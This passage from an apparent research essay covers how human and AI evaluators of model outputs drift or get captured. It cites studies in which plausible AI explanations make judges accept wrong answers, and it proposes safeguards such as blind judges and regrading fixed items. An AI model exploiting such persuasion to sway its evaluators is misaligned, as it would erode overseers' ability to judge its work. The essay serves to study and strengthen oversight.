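Judges also may not follow a written rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria while keeping the answers the same. AI judges should have reversed their verdicts every time, but they did so in only 17 percent of cases in one set of tests and 32 percent in another. People can drift from written criteria too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators became more familiar with their criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate, and they tended to trust answers that cited more sources, regardless of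 the sources' quality.

### Judges who haven't seen the explanation

Another safeguard is to have some people judge the output without the AI's explanation. If an overseer assigns judges at random, and those who read the explanation favor design A while the others favor B, the explanation caused the difference. This is worth checking because *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers.

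But explanations can also help people notice mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with different kinds of AI support. Those who saw AI-written explanations recovered from 47.5 percent of the AI's errors, more than any other group. So withholding explanations may protect judges from persuasion but also make them miss useful facts, such as B's privacy score of 8 in the software example.

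An overseer could give evaluators a list of checked facts without the stories about slow software. But someone would have to choose the facts, and a list with ten facts about speed and one about privacy could also shift the evaluators' priorities.

It may be cheaper to use the same judges but control what they see and when. *WhoSaidIt* showed annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded their own. This captures their judgment before the model can influence it, though people may then stick to that judgment just to be consistent. When developers tried EvalGen, one of them twice gave an output a bad grade for that reason, without thinking it was bad.

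*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system that shows judges two conflicting model outputs instead of a single suggestion, which should reduce anchoring on one answer. But both outputs may emphasize the same criterion. For example, two explanations that disagree about which design is faster will both draw attention to speed.

### Grading the same items again

The safeguards so far are meant to keep the evaluator's standard from shifting. An overseer can also let it shift and measure the change by having the evaluator regrade old items.

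In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) develops this method for AI judges that monitor a product. If the judge's scores fall, the product may have got worse, or the company that runs the judge may have updated the judge. Li sets aside a group of items with fixed human labels and has the judge regrade one of them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human labels shifts, the judge has changed.

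Li tested this in simulations. With 200 fixed items and one regrading for every five new outputs, the method detected a switch to a different version of the judge in all 60 runs. When Li told the judge to grade more strictly, the method gave the right verdict in 110 of 120 runs, provided the method waited long enough before blaming the product. This monitoring cost about 64 percent as much as having the judge grade everything. Making fewer checks can lead the method to blame the wrong cause, as well as make it less sensitive. With 50 fixed items and one regrading for every 20 outputs, it blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

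People are harder to check because they may remember items they have already graded, so an overseer should mix old items with new ones and leave time between gradings. The choice of items also matters. Suppose an evaluator's weight on speed rises from 0.4 to 0.7 between January and June. In January, the system delivers design A. In June, it delivers design C, which scores 9 for speed and 3 for privacy, and the overseer also asks the evaluator to regrade A and B.

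| Design | Speed | Privacy | Grade in January | Grade in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| C | 9 | 3 | Not yet made | 7.2 |

The grade for the system's work rose by 2.2 points, from 5.0 to 7.2. If the overseer uses only A as the repeated item, whose grade rose by 1.5, they would attribute 1.5 points to the change in the evaluator and the other 0.7 to a better design. If they use only B, whose grade fell by 1.2, the same correction gives a design improvement of 3.4 points. The average grade of A and B rose by only 0.15, which would suggest that the evaluator had hardly changed.

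The overseer learns more by comparing the two grades. The grade for the fast design, A, rose and the grade for the private one, B, fell. This points to a change in the evaluator's weights, since greater generosity would have raised both grades. A's lead over B is 9*w* − 5, where *w* is the weight on speed. The lead went from −1.4 to 1.3, so *w* went from 0.4 to 0.7. Any added generosity would not affect this estimate, because it would raise both grades equally and leave the lead unchanged.

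This assumes that the evaluator still accepts the same facts about both designs and grades them precisely. Individual ratings in Zhang and colleagues' study had a typical error of about 1.6 points. With errors that large, an estimate of *w* from one pair of designs would typically be off by about 0.25, which is nearly as big as the shift. Using 25 similar pairs would reduce the error to about 0.05, but the evaluator would have to regrade 50 old designs.

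Even precise measurements wouldn't show which weights to use. C is better than A by 0.7 points under the new weights and by 0.4 under the old ones. Li acknowledges a similar limit, that fixed human labels go stale if the meaning of quality changes, and recommends having people relabel periodically. But if those people have been grading the system's outputs in the meantime, their new labels could reflect either learning or capture.

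### Telling learning from capture

When there is a right answer, an overseer can check whether an evaluator has become better at telling good outputs from bad ones. An evaluator that had learned something would accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies this test to 14 AI judges. Plausible explanations made the judges about 11 percentage points less likely to reject correct answers, but also less likely to reject wrong ones. On average, the judges accepted more answers without clearly getting better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

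There is no agreed right answer for how much speed should count, so the overseer would need a different test. One option is to have half the evaluators start by grading fast designs with weak privacy, while the other half start with slow designs with strong privacy. Each group would then grade the other's designs, and finally everyone would grade the same new set. If the groups reach similar weights after seeing both kinds, grading has probably taught them something about what they want. If each group still favors the kind it saw first, its standards depend on the order in which it saw the designs. Agreement among people who have all seen the same outputs, as in Szymanski and colleagues' study, can't show which of these happened.

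Another useful check is whether new criteria ever count against the system. The dietitian's rule against the paleo diet did, so getting used to the system's responses doesn't explain the rule. It is more suspicious when people relax a rule exactly where the system falls short, though they may have good reason to do so.

An overseer could ask the two developers why they relaxed the rule about proper nouns, then give their reasons to people who do similar work but haven't seen the outputs. If those people agree that the old rule was too strict, the change doesn't depend on being used to the model. If they disagree, the developers may still have learned something from grading that is hard to explain. The overseer could then have a new group grade a different model on the same tweets. If that model usually returns proper nouns and the group still decides that "most" is good enough, the relaxed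 rule probably reflects the task. If the group insists on "all", the developers probably fitted their rule to the model they were grading.
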